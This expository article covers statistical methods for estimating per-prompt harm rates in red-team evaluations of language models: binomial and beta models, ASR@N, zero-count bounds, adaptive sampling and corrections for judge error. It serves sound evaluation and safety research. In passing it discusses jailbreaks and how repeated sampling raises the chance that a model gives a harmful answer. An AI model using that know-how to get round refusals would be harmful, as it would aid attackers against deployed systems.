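# Statistical models of per-prompt harm rates in red-team evaluations

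## What a per-prompt harm rate is

Red teaming is the practice of deliberately attacking a system to learn how it fails. A red-team evaluation of a language model usually starts with a list of prompts that ask for something the model should refuse, such as a phishing email or abuse aimed at a minority. The evaluators send each prompt to the model and count the harmful responses. In the past, they ran such exercises mainly to collect examples of bad behaviour. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes how evaluators now routinely report an attack success rate and use it to claim that one model is safer than another or that one attack works better than others.

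Harm rates have to be estimated statistically because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. It writes a response one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random. The temperature setting controls how random the draw is. Near zero, the software almost always takes the most likely token, so the response barely changes between runs; at 1, it draws in proportion to the model's probabilities. The same prompt can therefore produce nineteen refusals and then the phishing email on the twentieth run.

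A judge then gives a verdict on each response. The judge may be a person, a program that searches for refusal phrases, or a second language model with written instructions. Analysts code the verdict as 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. If the judge gives a graded score, the evaluators choose a cut-off. For example, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge that scores responses from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and counts 0.75 or more as harmful. An attempt is one sampled response together with its verdict.

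### The definition and its conditions

The harm rate of a prompt is the probability that the judge rules one sampled response of a given model to that prompt harmful. Its symbol is the Greek letter theta, θ. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, write it as

θ = P(b(y) = 1 | x)

where x is the prompt, y is a response that the model draws at random for that prompt, and b(y) is the verdict. Angell and colleagues define the same quantity under the name "query-risk". It is the share of harmful verdicts that an evaluator would reach after endless attempts on the same prompt. Nobody can make endless attempts, so evaluators can only estimate θ.

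A prompt has a harm rate θ only for a given model, system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, placed before the user's text), temperature and judge, and changing any of these can change θ. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 100 harmful requests to Llama 2 chat models under 49 combinations of sampling settings, collecting 49 responses per request under each combination. The average success rate of a single response stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, but the rates for individual prompts changed considerably. As the temperature rose, many prompts became less likely to succeed, while others rose from a rate of practically zero to slightly above it.

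The choice of judge can matter just as much. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, undisguised, 100 times each. A keyword judge, which flags any response without a stock phrase of refusal, found a success on every request. A Qwen3 language model following a published scoring guide found one on half of them. Some of the responses were incoherent or off topic, and a keyword judge can count these as successes. Judges also make mistakes, so θ measures their verdicts directly and harm only indirectly. Kher and colleagues point out that if the judge is itself random, θ averages over the judge's chance variation as well as the model's.

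The unit of analysis has to be the exact text of a prompt, because the same request in other words has its own harm rate. Angell and colleagues used a language model, Grok-3, to rephrase 309 harmful requests 25 times each, with no attempt at trickery, and estimated the harm rate of every version. For one question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the harm rate of the model Qwen2.5-7B was about 2 in 10,000. For one of the rephrasings, it was 45%. This is an extreme pair, because that rephrasing was the worst of the 25.

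### Harm rate, observed share and attack success rate

An invented test makes the differences between these quantities concrete. Ten prompts go to one model, with 20 attempts on each.

| Prompt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses out of 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 17 |
| Observed share | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 5% | 5% | 15% | 40% | 85% |

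The observed share is k/n, the number of harmful verdicts k divided by the number of attempts n. For prompt 9 it is 8/20, or 40%. This share estimates the prompt's harm rate θ, and another 20 attempts would probably give a somewhat different estimate. With a single attempt, the observed share can only be 0 or 1, whatever θ is. For this reason, the one-attempt values plotted in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) are averages over many prompts.

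The pooled rate is the share of harmful verdicts across all attempts, here 30 out of 200, or 15%. It equals the average of the ten observed shares because every prompt had the same number of attempts. But only prompt 8 has a share of 15%. Seven prompts are at 5% or below, and the last two are far above 15%.

The pooled rate is one version of the attack success rate (ASR), the share of prompts or attempts in a test that yield a response the judge rules harmful. The rate over prompts can differ greatly from the rate over attempts. Many published figures count a request as a success if any one of several attempts on it succeeded. Where the test allows N attempts per prompt, this figure is called ASR@N. Nguyen and colleagues stress that such a rate is a fraction of goals, meaning the things the attacker asks for, and Chouldechova and colleagues find the name "attack success rate" misleading because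 it suggests a fraction of attacks. In the invented test, the ASR over attempts is 15%, while ASR@20 is 50% because five of the ten prompts drew at least one harmful response.

ASR@N also rises with N even when the harm rates stay the same. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a request with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 independent attempts.

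### The play of chance in a count

The simplest model of a single attempt is the Bernoulli distribution, which takes the value 1 with probability θ and 0 with probability 1 − θ. Its mean is θ and its variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is θ(1 − θ). The variance is greatest at θ = 0.5, where the outcome is hardest to guess, and falls to 0 as θ approaches 0 or 1.

If an evaluator makes n attempts on one prompt, each a fresh conversation with its own random draw, the attempts are independent and the number of harmful verdicts follows the binomial distribution:

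P(k harmful out of n) = C(n, k) θ^k (1 − θ)^(n − k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n attempts are harmful. The count of harmful attempts has mean nθ and variance nθ(1 − θ). The model does not hold if an attacker adapts each new attempt to the last reply, because the attempts are then not independent and do not share one probability.

Dividing the count by n gives the observed share, which has variance θ(1 − θ)/n. The square root of this variance is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true value if the test were repeated many times. Since θ is unknown, analysts use the observed share in its place. Prompt 9, with 20 attempts, then has an estimated harm rate of 40% and a standard error of 11 percentage points.

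### Two standard errors for one average

The same reasoning seems to supply a standard error for the pooled rate. There are 200 attempts with an overall rate of 15%, so the formula gives

√(0.15 × 0.85 / 200) = 0.025

or 2.5 points. An analyst could also take the ten prompts as the sample. The ten observed shares have a standard deviation of 27.6 points, and division by the square root of 10 gives a standard error of 8.7 points. Both calculations use the same data and the same estimate, yet the second error is about three and a half times the first.

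The two figures differ because the attempts are grouped by prompt. The first formula would be right if all ten prompts had the same harm rate, or if each of the 200 attempts had used a different prompt, but neither is true here. The twenty attempts on prompt 10 provide a lot of evidence about that prompt but very little about prompts in general. Without prompt 10, the pooled rate would have been 13 out of 180, or 7%. The 2.5 points don't account for this dependence on which prompts were chosen.

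The variance of an observed share, when the prompt itself is a random draw from some larger population, has two parts:

variance of k/n = variance of θ across prompts + average of θ(1 − θ)/n

In the invented test, the observed shares have a variance of 0.076. Chance within the 20 attempts accounts for about 0.003 of that. Nearly all the rest comes from real differences between prompts. Running more attempts on the same ten prompts would not reduce those differences.

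The standard error an evaluator needs depends on what they want to estimate. *New Report*, a summary that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in February 2026, distinguishes two kinds of accuracy in question-answering tests. "Benchmark accuracy" is performance on the fixed set of questions in the test, and "generalized accuracy" is performance across the wider set of similar questions. The standard deviation of the results divided by the square root of the number of questions is a valid standard error for generalized accuracy but is too large for benchmark accuracy.

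Likewise with harm rates, someone who cares only about these ten prompts need not count the differences between them as error, and the standard error is then a little under 2 points. The figure of 2.5 is therefore slightly too large for that purpose and far too small for drawing conclusions about other prompts. Angell and colleagues hold that risk evaluations are meant to support inference about new prompts after release, and on that view the standard error to report is 8.7 points.

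### Four problems in the data

The invented counts, like many real ones, are hard to model because the rates lie between 0 and 1 and vary widely, the prompts may resemble one another, and many of the observed shares are exactly zero.

A harm rate cannot fall below 0 or rise above 1, and harm rates tend to crowd against the lower limit. The usual 95% confidence interval, two standard errors either side of the estimate, would here run from about −2% to 32%. Analysts often avoid such nonsense by working with the logit of the rate:

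logit(θ) = ln(θ / (1 − θ))

The fraction inside the logarithm is the odds, the chance of a harmful response divided by the chance of a harmless one. The logit maps rates between 0 and 1 onto the whole number line. A rate of 50% has a logit of 0, 15% has −1.7, 1% has −4.6 and 0.1% has −6.9. Equal steps on this scale multiply the odds by equal factors, so the step from 0.1% to 1% is as long as the step from 50% to 91%. The logit suits harm rates because a tenfold change near zero may matter a great deal but would be barely visible on the ordinary scale.

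The two standard errors differ because of this spread. If every prompt had a harm rate of 15%, the number of harmful responses out of 20 would average 3, and only about 4% of prompts would have none, but five of the ten prompts have none. A count of 17 or more would occur less than once in a hundred billion prompts. Statisticians call such excess spread overdispersion. It also occurs in real data. Kher and colleagues sent the 100 harmful prompts of the JailbreakBench test set to gpt-4o-mini, which refused most of them more than 95% of the time. They also estimated a 0.9 probability that the model refused at least one prompt less than 2% of the time. An attacker who found such a prompt would succeed on almost every attempt, and the average over the hundred prompts would not reveal it.

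A model of widely spread rates needs a distribution for θ itself, and the usual choice is the beta distribution. It lives on the interval from 0 to 1 and has two positive parameters, a and b. Its density at θ is proportional to

θ^(a − 1) (1 − θ)^(b − 1)

The mean is a/(a + b). For a given mean m, the variance is m(1 − m)/(a + b + 1), so the rates are more spread out when a + b is smaller. When a is below 1, the density grows without limit as θ approaches 0, and prompts cluster there. When b is below 1, the same happens near 1. If both exceed 1, the density falls to zero at both ends and has a single peak between them. The three distributions below all have a mean of 15%.

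| a | b | Shape | Standard deviation of θ | Prompts with θ below 1% | Prompts with θ above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 85 | Hump around 15% | 4 points | practically none | practically none |
| 0.6 | 3.4 | Pile-up near zero with a long tail | 16 points | 14% | 5% |
| 0.15 | 0.85 | U, with much the taller arm at zero | 25 points | 48% | 12% |

Humps seem to be rare in practice. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, fitted beta distributions to 159 harmful requests under twelve combinations of attack, model and judge. None of the twelve fits has a hump. Eight pile up near 0, two are U-shaped, and two, both for a strong attack on Llama-3.1-8B, pile up near 1. The attack produced a new version of the prompt at every attempt, so each θ is the rate for a request under a given attack, not for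 one fixed text. Rates for fixed texts could well be even more scattered, since they aren't averaged over different wordings.

Even the larger standard error, 8.7 points, assumes that the ten prompts are independent draws. If prompts 9 and 10 came from one template, the test would contain fewer than ten separate pieces of evidence, and the true uncertainty would probably be greater. Test sets often grow by adding such related prompts. For example, the 7,725 prompts that Angell and colleagues collected are rephrasings of only 309 requests.

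The zeros are the hardest to interpret. For prompts 1 to 5, the standard error formula gives exactly 0, which wrongly implies that 20 refusals prove a harmful response is impossible, and the logit of an observed share of 0 is minus infinity. Yet a prompt with a harm rate of 5% produces no harmful response in 20 attempts 36% of the time, and a prompt with a rate of 1% does so 82% of the time. Angell and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely response was harmful for 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. When they sampled 10,000 responses per request, 74% of the requests drew at least one harmful response. Some of the five zeros in the invented test could likewise come from prompts with harm rates of 1% or more, and others from prompts with rates thousands of times smaller.

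## Choosing the quantity to estimate and the number of responses

The invented test used 200 attempts on ten prompts and gave an average harm rate of 15%, with a standard error of 8.7 percentage points for prompts in general. Another evaluator could have used the same 200 attempts on 200 different prompts, or on the few prompts whose rates were hardest to estimate. The best plan depends on the target quantity, which is the number the evaluators want to estimate.

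### Four target quantities

A target quantity is a summary that an evaluator could compute exactly if they knew every prompt's θ. Four target quantities matter most in red teaming.

| Target quantity | Definition | Rough value in the invented test |
|---|---|---|
| Mean harm rate | average of θ | 15% |
| Number of prompts above a threshold | count of prompts with θ above, say, 10% | 3 of 10 |
| Highest harm rate | largest θ | 85% |
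| ASR@N | average of 1 − (1 − θ)^N | 15% for N = 1, about 30% for N = 5, 50% for N = 20 |

An operator can use the mean harm rate to estimate how many harmful responses to expect from a stream of similar requests. The number of requests with rates above a threshold shows how many fail regularly. The highest rate matters when a single dangerous answer would do serious harm, and ASR@N applies when an attacker can make N attempts.

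Two models can tie on one of these quantities and differ widely on the others. Suppose a second model had a harm rate of exactly 15% on each of the ten prompts. Its mean would be the same, but its ASR@20 would be 96% instead of 50%. It would have ten prompts above the 10% threshold instead of three, and a highest rate of 15% instead of 85%. Kher and colleagues found a real case outside red teaming. They used a judge to compare answers from gpt-4o-mini and gpt-4.1-nano to the 80 opening prompts of MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability. The judge preferred gpt-4o-mini about half the time overall, but it preferred gpt-4o-mini with a probability above 75% on 23 of the prompts, and gpt-4.1-nano equally reliably on about 20 others.

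### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that attack success rates are estimates, and that comparing two of them means comparing the quantities they estimate. They require that the quantities be worth comparing, which they call conceptual coherence, and that the rates measure those quantities validly. Their analogy is a hypothetical medical trial that compares three-year survival under the standard treatment with two-year survival under a new one, a comparison that would not be meaningful even with a huge sample.

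They found the same fault in a published comparison of two jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model past its refusals. The reported success rates on Llama 2-13B were 89% and 31%. The experimenters got the 89% figure by drawing 392 responses per request and keeping the one that scored as most harmful, while they drew only one response per request for the 31% figure. A request with a harm rate of 1% has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 attempts, so the gap is weak evidence about which jailbreak is better.

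Chouldechova and colleagues also tested repeated sampling without a jailbreak. They took 160 requests from a large study of 17 jailbreaks, sent them unmodified to Llama 2-7B, and drew 50 responses to each at a temperature of 2. For 83% of the requests, at least one response was judged harmful. The best of the 17 jailbreaks had scored 88% on the same model in the original study, also with about 50 tries. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but an evaluator who reports ASR@50 for a new jailbreak should also report it for the unmodified requests.

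### Which prompts the result is about

Every target quantity also depends on a population of prompts, either the test prompts alone or a larger set they are meant to represent, such as all requests that break a company's usage policy. For a larger population, the mean and ASR@N become averages over it, and the count above a threshold becomes a share. The highest rate is harder to extend to a larger population, because adding prompts can raise it but never lower it. It is well defined only for a stated set or number of prompts, and predicting it for a larger number requires extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima.

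Test prompts may poorly represent the population they are supposed to sample. The 160 requests above were meant to violate the policies of major AI providers, yet one asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten political requests against OpenAI's policy and judged that a compliant answer would clearly violate it for one request, arguably for seven and not at all for two. A high success rate on such prompts does not show that a model is unsafe.

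The opposite error is to conclude too much from a good result. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, describes a hypothetical model that causes harm only on a kind of request that is nearly absent from the test but very common after release. Without an assumption that links the test requests to those after release, a test with no harmful responses places no upper limit on the harm rate in use. Kaur also compared the wording of two public sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On a text similarity scale, the benchmark prompts averaged 0.19 with one another and 0.055 with the real queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, however, and the benchmarks may be closer to what attackers send. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this.

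Even a precise report can leave unclear which quantity it estimates. Kaur cites the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 held-out prompts (1.2%, 95% interval 0.3% to 3.1%) drew a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. But the evaluators sampled five responses to each prompt, and the card does not give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640. If one harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, between 4 and 20 responses were harmful, and the mean harm rate across the 328 prompts was between 0.2% and 1.2%.

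### More prompts or more attempts

The two parts of an observed share's variance, the variance of θ and the average of θ(1 − θ)/n, also show how to divide a budget when the target is the mean harm rate over a population. If an evaluator draws M prompts independently and makes n attempts on each, averaging over the prompts divides both parts by M:

variance of the estimated mean = (variance of θ)/M + (average of θ(1 − θ))/(Mn)

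The number of attempts n appears only in the second term. The first term falls only when the evaluator adds prompts.

In the invented test, the average of θ(1 − θ) is about 0.062, estimated from the observed shares with a factor of 20/19 to correct for their sampling error. Subtracting 0.062/20 from the variance of the observed shares, 0.076, leaves 0.073 for the variance of θ. With these two values, the formula gives the standard error of any design.

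| Prompts | Attempts per prompt | Total attempts | Standard error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 200 | 8.7 points |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 8.5 points |
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 4.6 points |
| 100 | 2 | 200 | 3.2 points |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 2.6 points |

Making fifty times as many attempts on the same ten prompts would barely reduce the error, while spreading the original 200 attempts over 200 prompts would cut it by more than two thirds, to 2.6 points. This is almost the same as the 2.5 points from the simple binomial formula.

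New prompts cost money too, since someone has to write and check them. If a prompt costs c times as much as an attempt, the variance for a given budget is lowest at

n = √(c × (average of θ(1 − θ)) / (variance of θ))

For the invented test, this comes to about nine attempts per prompt when c = 100, and one when adding a prompt takes the same resources as adding an attempt. These variances are rough estimates. Without prompt 10, the estimated variance of θ would fall from 0.073 to 0.015, so a plan based on ten pilot prompts could be well off.

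### When repeated attempts are necessary

One attempt per prompt is an efficient way to estimate the mean harm rate but gives little information about most other quantities. If 15% of 200 single attempts are harmful, every prompt might have a harm rate of 15%, or 30 prompts might always fail and the rest never. The data would look the same either way, but ASR@20 would be 96% in the first case and 15% in the second. Kher and colleagues similarly note that one response to a prompt cannot distinguish a harm rate of 0.6 from a rate of 0.99.

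With many prompts, two attempts per prompt are enough to estimate the spread of θ, because the share of prompts on which both attempts are harmful estimates the average of θ². In the table above, the second attempt raises the standard error of the mean only from 2.6 to 3.2 points. The other quantities need more attempts. An evaluator can observe ASR@N directly only with at least N attempts per prompt, and with fewer must extrapolate from a model of how θ varies. Counting the prompts above a threshold or finding the highest rate requires fairly accurate estimates of individual rates. For a prompt with θ = 40%, the standard error is 11 points after 20 attempts and still 5 after 100.

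Repeated attempts also help when the test prompts are the whole population of interest, because only the second term of the formula then counts as error. For the ten invented prompts, the standard error would be about 8 points with one attempt each and a little under 2 with 20.

Evaluators who repeat a small test several times can overstate its precision, because five runs of 30 prompts still contain only 30 prompts. To generalise beyond them, an analyst should average the runs for each prompt and then compute the interval from the 30 averages. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) addresses tests of fewer than 100 items. Drawing on simulations, it advises against bootstrap confidence intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the observed results, because they are often miscalibrated in small samples. Its software, evalstats, reports the variation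 between runs on each item alongside the means, since an average over runs hides disagreement between them. The software gives no statistics for fewer than 15 items, so it would give none for the invented test, despite its 200 attempts.

### When no response is harmful

Half of the invented prompts drew no harmful response, and for them the usual standard error is a meaningless zero. An upper bound is still available. If n attempts are independent and each has probability θ of a harmful response, the chance of seeing none is (1 − θ)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of θ at which this chance falls to 5%:

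θ = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. For prompt 1, with no harmful response in 20 attempts, the exact bound is 14% and the rule gives 15%.

The bound applies to a single harm rate or to the mean of a population from which the evaluator draws a fresh prompt for every attempt. Kaur calculates that if 520 prompts, the number in AdvBench, draw no harmful responses in one attempt each, the upper bound is 0.57%, or about one in 174. This bounds the average harm rate, but for any individual prompt, one refusal rules out only harm rates above 95%. If the evaluator instead made 52 attempts on each of ten prompts and saw no harmful responses, the total would still be 520 attempts, but the sample would include only ten prompts from the population. The evaluator could then say with 95% confidence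 only that fewer than 26% of prompts in that population would yield a harmful response within 52 attempts.

Before seeing the results, the analyst must also decide which attempts to count. Prompts 1 to 5 together had 100 attempts and no harmful responses, but an upper bound of 3% on the group's harm rate would be wrong, because the analyst would have chosen those prompts for having none.

The formula can also be solved for the number of prompts an evaluator needs. If the true harm rate is 1 in 1,000, a test of 520 independent prompts has a 59% chance of producing no harmful responses. According to Kaur, keeping that chance below 5% takes 299 prompts for a harm rate of 1%, about 3,000 for 0.1% and about 30,000 for 0.01%. Comparing two models takes more data. Kaur estimates that a test needs about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%.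 This estimate assumes independent samples. Giving both models the same prompts may reduce the number, because the differences between prompts then partly cancel out.

### Choosing the next prompt from the results so far

When the goal is to count the prompts in a fixed set whose harm rates are above a threshold, giving every prompt the same number of attempts is wasteful. For example, prompt 10 needs no more attempts to establish that its harm rate is above 10%. The method of Kher and colleagues chooses which prompt to try next after each response.

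It starts with a beta distribution for each prompt, called the prior, which describes what the evaluator believes about θ before seeing any data. After k harmful responses in n attempts, a prior with parameters a and b becomes a beta distribution with parameters a + k and b + n − k, called the posterior. The calculation is that simple because the beta and binomial formulas multiply into another beta. Kher and colleagues set a = b = 0.5 in their sequential experiments. (They apply the method to the probability of a desired result, such as a refusal; here it is turned round to fit harm rates.)

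Each prompt's posterior gives the probability, γ, that its θ is above the threshold. The number of prompts above the threshold is a sum of independent yes-or-no outcomes with different probabilities, so its expected value is the sum of the γ values and its variance is the sum of γ(1 − γ). A prompt adds most to this variance when γ is near one half and nothing when γ is 0 or 1.

For every prompt, the evaluator then works out how much one more attempt would be expected to reduce that variance. The calculation considers both possible verdicts, recomputes γ for each, and weights the two results by the current estimate of θ. The next attempt goes to the prompt with the largest expected reduction. Applied to the invented test with a threshold of 10%, the method gives these values:

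| Prompts | Harmful responses out of 20 | Probability that θ is above 10% | Expected fall in variance from one more attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 0 | 4% | 0.0008 |
| 6 and 7 | 1 | 24% | 0.0055 |
| 8 | 3 | 79% | 0.0030 |
| 9 | 8 | over 99.9% | practically 0 |
| 10 | 17 | practically 100% | practically 0 |

The expected number of prompts with harm rates above 10% is about 3.5, with a standard deviation of 0.85. The next attempt should go to prompt 6 or 7, where a harmful response would raise the probability of a harm rate above 10% from 24% to 51%, and a harmless one would lower it to 22%. The prior still matters after 20 attempts. With a uniform prior (a = b = 1), this probability would be 11% instead of 4% for each of the first five prompts, and the expected count would be 4.1.

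Kher and colleagues tested a "greedy" version, which weights the verdicts by the posterior mean of θ, and a version called Thompson sampling, which uses a random draw from the posterior instead. The baseline was round-robin sampling, which goes through all the prompts in turn. They stored a pool of responses to each prompt and drew from it for up to 1,000 simulated runs, rather than querying the models again for each run. They measured the saving as the share of the round-robin budget that the greedy version could leave unused and still match round-robin's final accuracy.

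| Test set | Prompts | Threshold in the main experiment | Saving at that threshold | Savings at other thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 80 | 75% | 48% | 30% to 74% |
| GAIA (questions that require web searches) | 27 | 90% | 40% | 40% to 67% |
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 15 | 90% | 47% | 20% to 53% |
| JailbreakBench (harmful requests) | 100 | 95% | 0% | 54% to 84% at 80% and below |

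The reported saving on MT-Bench is above 50% in the main text but 48% in the detailed results. At two other thresholds on MT-Bench, the greedy version never reached round-robin's final accuracy.

On JailbreakBench, the aim was to count the prompts that gpt-4o-mini refused more than 95% of the time. Nearly all of them met that standard, but confirming it takes many refusals. After twenty in a row, the probability that a prompt's harm rate is above 5% is still about 15%. Most prompts therefore remained similarly uncertain, and the adaptive method sampled many of the same ones as round-robin did. At a threshold of 80% or lower, a few refusals were enough to classify most prompts, so the adaptive method could concentrate on the uncertain ones. Its gain over round-robin is smallest at the strict threshold, which evaluators of well-defended models will often care about.

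The reported savings also depend on the reference used to measure error. Because the true rates are unknown, Kher and colleagues measured error against the posterior given every stored response. They had only 20 stored responses per prompt for the agent tasks, GAIA and ALFWorld, where round-robin's error after ten attempts per prompt was more than three times the greedy error. When they measured against a simple count of observed shares above the threshold instead, round-robin's error was only 2% to 11% larger than the greedy error. On MT-Bench, the advantage hardly depended on the reference. The prior is also a weakness on JailbreakBench, where switching among five plausible priors changed the greedy version's error after five attempts per prompt by up to 70 prompts out of 100.

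The method treats the prompts as independent and the set as fixed, so its result does not extend to new prompts. Adaptive sampling rules out the pooled rate over all attempts, which would give extra weight to the prompts that were hardest to classify, and ordinary confidence intervals, which assume that the evaluator fixed the number of attempts in advance. The posteriors remain valid under adaptive sampling.

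### What additional runs changed in two experiments

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* compared 3 responses per prompt with 100, using the same 90 prompts (five from each of 18 risk categories) and four models at a temperature of 0. With 3 responses, Gemma 3N E4B and GPT-OSS-20B had nearly equal scores of 0.978 and 0.989, where 1 is perfectly safe. With 100 responses, their failure rates were 19.5% and 7.8%, a 2.5-fold difference. These failures included incoherent answers and answers that avoided the request without refusing it. The rates of harmful responses alone were 5.4% and 1.3%.

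The number of responses cannot explain the whole change, though the paper takes the change as evidence that a few responses per prompt can conceal risk. An average over three responses is noisier than one over 100, but it isn't biased towards safety. The three-response score gives half credit for an answer that is neither harmful nor a refusal. Scored the same way, the 100-response results would be about 0.88 for Gemma and 0.92 for GPT-OSS. These values are 6 to 10 points below the reported scores, whereas chance would usually move a three-response score on the same 90 prompts by no more than about two points. Something else, perhaps in the generation or scoring, probably differed between the two phases.

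For all four models in the experiment, the share of prompts without a single failure was lower with 100 responses than with three. This follows almost automatically from the extra attempts, because that share is one minus ASR@N, counting failures instead of harmful responses, and should shrink as N grows.

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) found a shift in the other direction because they counted a prompt as a successful attack only if every evaluation run ended in a harmful verdict. Going from one run to ten lowered the measured success rate by 12 to 24 points in all 11 combinations of attack, model and judge they tested, including one drop from 96% to 80%. The abstract has a larger figure, a drop of up to 30 points. The size of the test is unclear, because the paper lists 10 prompts in one place and 1,000 in another. With only 10, a single prompt would move the rate by 10 points.

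Under this rule, the expected rate after k independent runs is the average of θ^k, which falls as k grows unless every θ is 0 or 1. In the invented test, no prompt was harmful in all 20 attempts, so the rate after 20 runs would be 0%, compared with an average of 15% and an ASR@20 of 50%. The single-run rate is an unbiased estimate of the mean, although Monteuuis and colleagues describe it as biased upwards. The ten-run rate measures how many attacks succeed every time. Monteuuis and colleagues traced the lower ten-run rate to the judge, which can give different verdicts on the same response when its temperature is above 0. With the judge's temperature at 0, the rate after ten runs was the same as after one.

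## Errors in judging whether a response is harmful

Setting the judge's temperature to 0 makes its verdicts more repeatable, but they can still be wrong. To measure the errors, an analyst needs a reference, usually the verdict of a person who reads the response carefully. People also disagree with each other, which a multilevel model can treat as a random effect. The harm rate θ is the rate at which the judge calls responses harmful, and the true rate π is the rate at which they are harmful by the reference standard.

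### Sensitivity, specificity and the observed rate

Sensitivity (Se) is the probability that the judge flags a harmful response. Specificity (Sp) is the probability that it passes a harmless one. The judge's harmful verdicts consist of the harmful responses it catches and the harmless ones it flags by mistake:

θ = Se × π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π)

Suppose a model gives 10,000 responses, 1% of them harmful, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%. The judge flags 90 of the 100 harmful responses and 297 (3%) of the 9,900 harmless ones. The observed harm rate is 387 in 10,000, or 3.9%, and only 90 of the 387 harmful verdicts (23%) are correct.

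Suppose 1% of responses are harmful and the judge has 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity. Specificity then matters much more than sensitivity because harmless responses outnumber harmful ones 99 to 1. Raising sensitivity to 100% would give an observed harm rate of 4.0%, while raising specificity to 99.7% would give 1.2%. A model that never gave a harmful response would still score 3%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the bias changes direction at a true rate of (1 − Sp)/(2 − Se − Sp), where Se is sensitivity and Sp is specificity. For this judge, that rate is 3/13, or about 23%. Above it, the judge misses more harmful responses than it wrongly flags harmless ones, so a true rate of 50% would be observed as 46.5%.

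### The Rogan-Gladen correction

An analyst who knows the judge's error rates can work backwards. Collecting the terms in π gives

θ = (1 − Sp) + π × (Se + Sp − 1)

and solving for π gives

π = (θ + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Rogan and Gladen proposed this estimator in 1978 for disease screening. For the judge above, it gives (0.0387 − 0.03)/0.87 = 1%, the true rate. The denominator is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags harmful and harmless responses at the same rate. When J is 0, the verdicts carry no information about π.

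The estimate is negative whenever the observed rate is below 1 − Sp. An observed rate of 2% gives an estimate of about −1.1%. This can happen by chance. With 200 independent responses and a true rate of 1%, about one test in five would give a negative estimate. The other possible cause is an incorrect value for the specificity. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) note in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that impossible estimates may arise when the data used to estimate the error rates do not apply to the study.

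Many analysts replace negative estimates with zero, which is safe for a single overall rate but not for rates that will be averaged later. If this judge had scored the invented test, the correction would lower the mean from 15% to 13.8%, and the five prompts with no harmful verdicts would each have an estimate of −3.4%. Replacing those five estimates with zero before averaging would raise the mean to 15.5%, above the uncorrected 15%.

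The correction doesn't help when the judge flags nothing, because an observed rate of zero gives a corrected rate of zero or less, whatever the sensitivity. In *Catching One in Five*, a 2026 study of agents that handle transactions, an automated judge found no defects in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23.

### Uncertainty about the judge

Sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates, from a validation sample of responses that both the judge and a person have labelled. With m₁ harmful and m₀ harmless responses in that sample, and n independent responses in the test, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

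[θ(1 − θ)/n + π² Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + (1 − π)² Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

When π is small, the last term in the brackets usually dominates. The table shows the standard error for the 1% example, with 10,000 test responses and 100 harmful responses in the validation sample.

| Harmless responses in the validation sample | Standard error of the corrected rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 points |
| 1,000 | 0.65 points |
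| 10,000 | 0.30 points |
| Error rates treated as known | 0.22 points |

With 100 harmless responses, the evaluator could not tell a 1% harm rate from zero, however many responses the judge scored. An interval that treats the error rates as known would leave out this uncertainty. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, criticise that practice in COVID-19 surveys. In an example from Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant women tested positive for HIV. Correcting for test errors lowers the estimated prevalence from 5.3% to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points. About four fifths of the variance comes from estimating the specificity from only 32 people without HIV.

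The formula assumes independent responses, so if the test has several attempts per prompt, the first term should use the larger standard error based on differences between prompts. A bootstrap can handle both sources of uncertainty. The analyst resamples whole prompts, redraws the two error rates from binomial distributions, and applies the correction each time. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses this method with scientific papers in place of prompts.

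### Errors that repeat within a prompt

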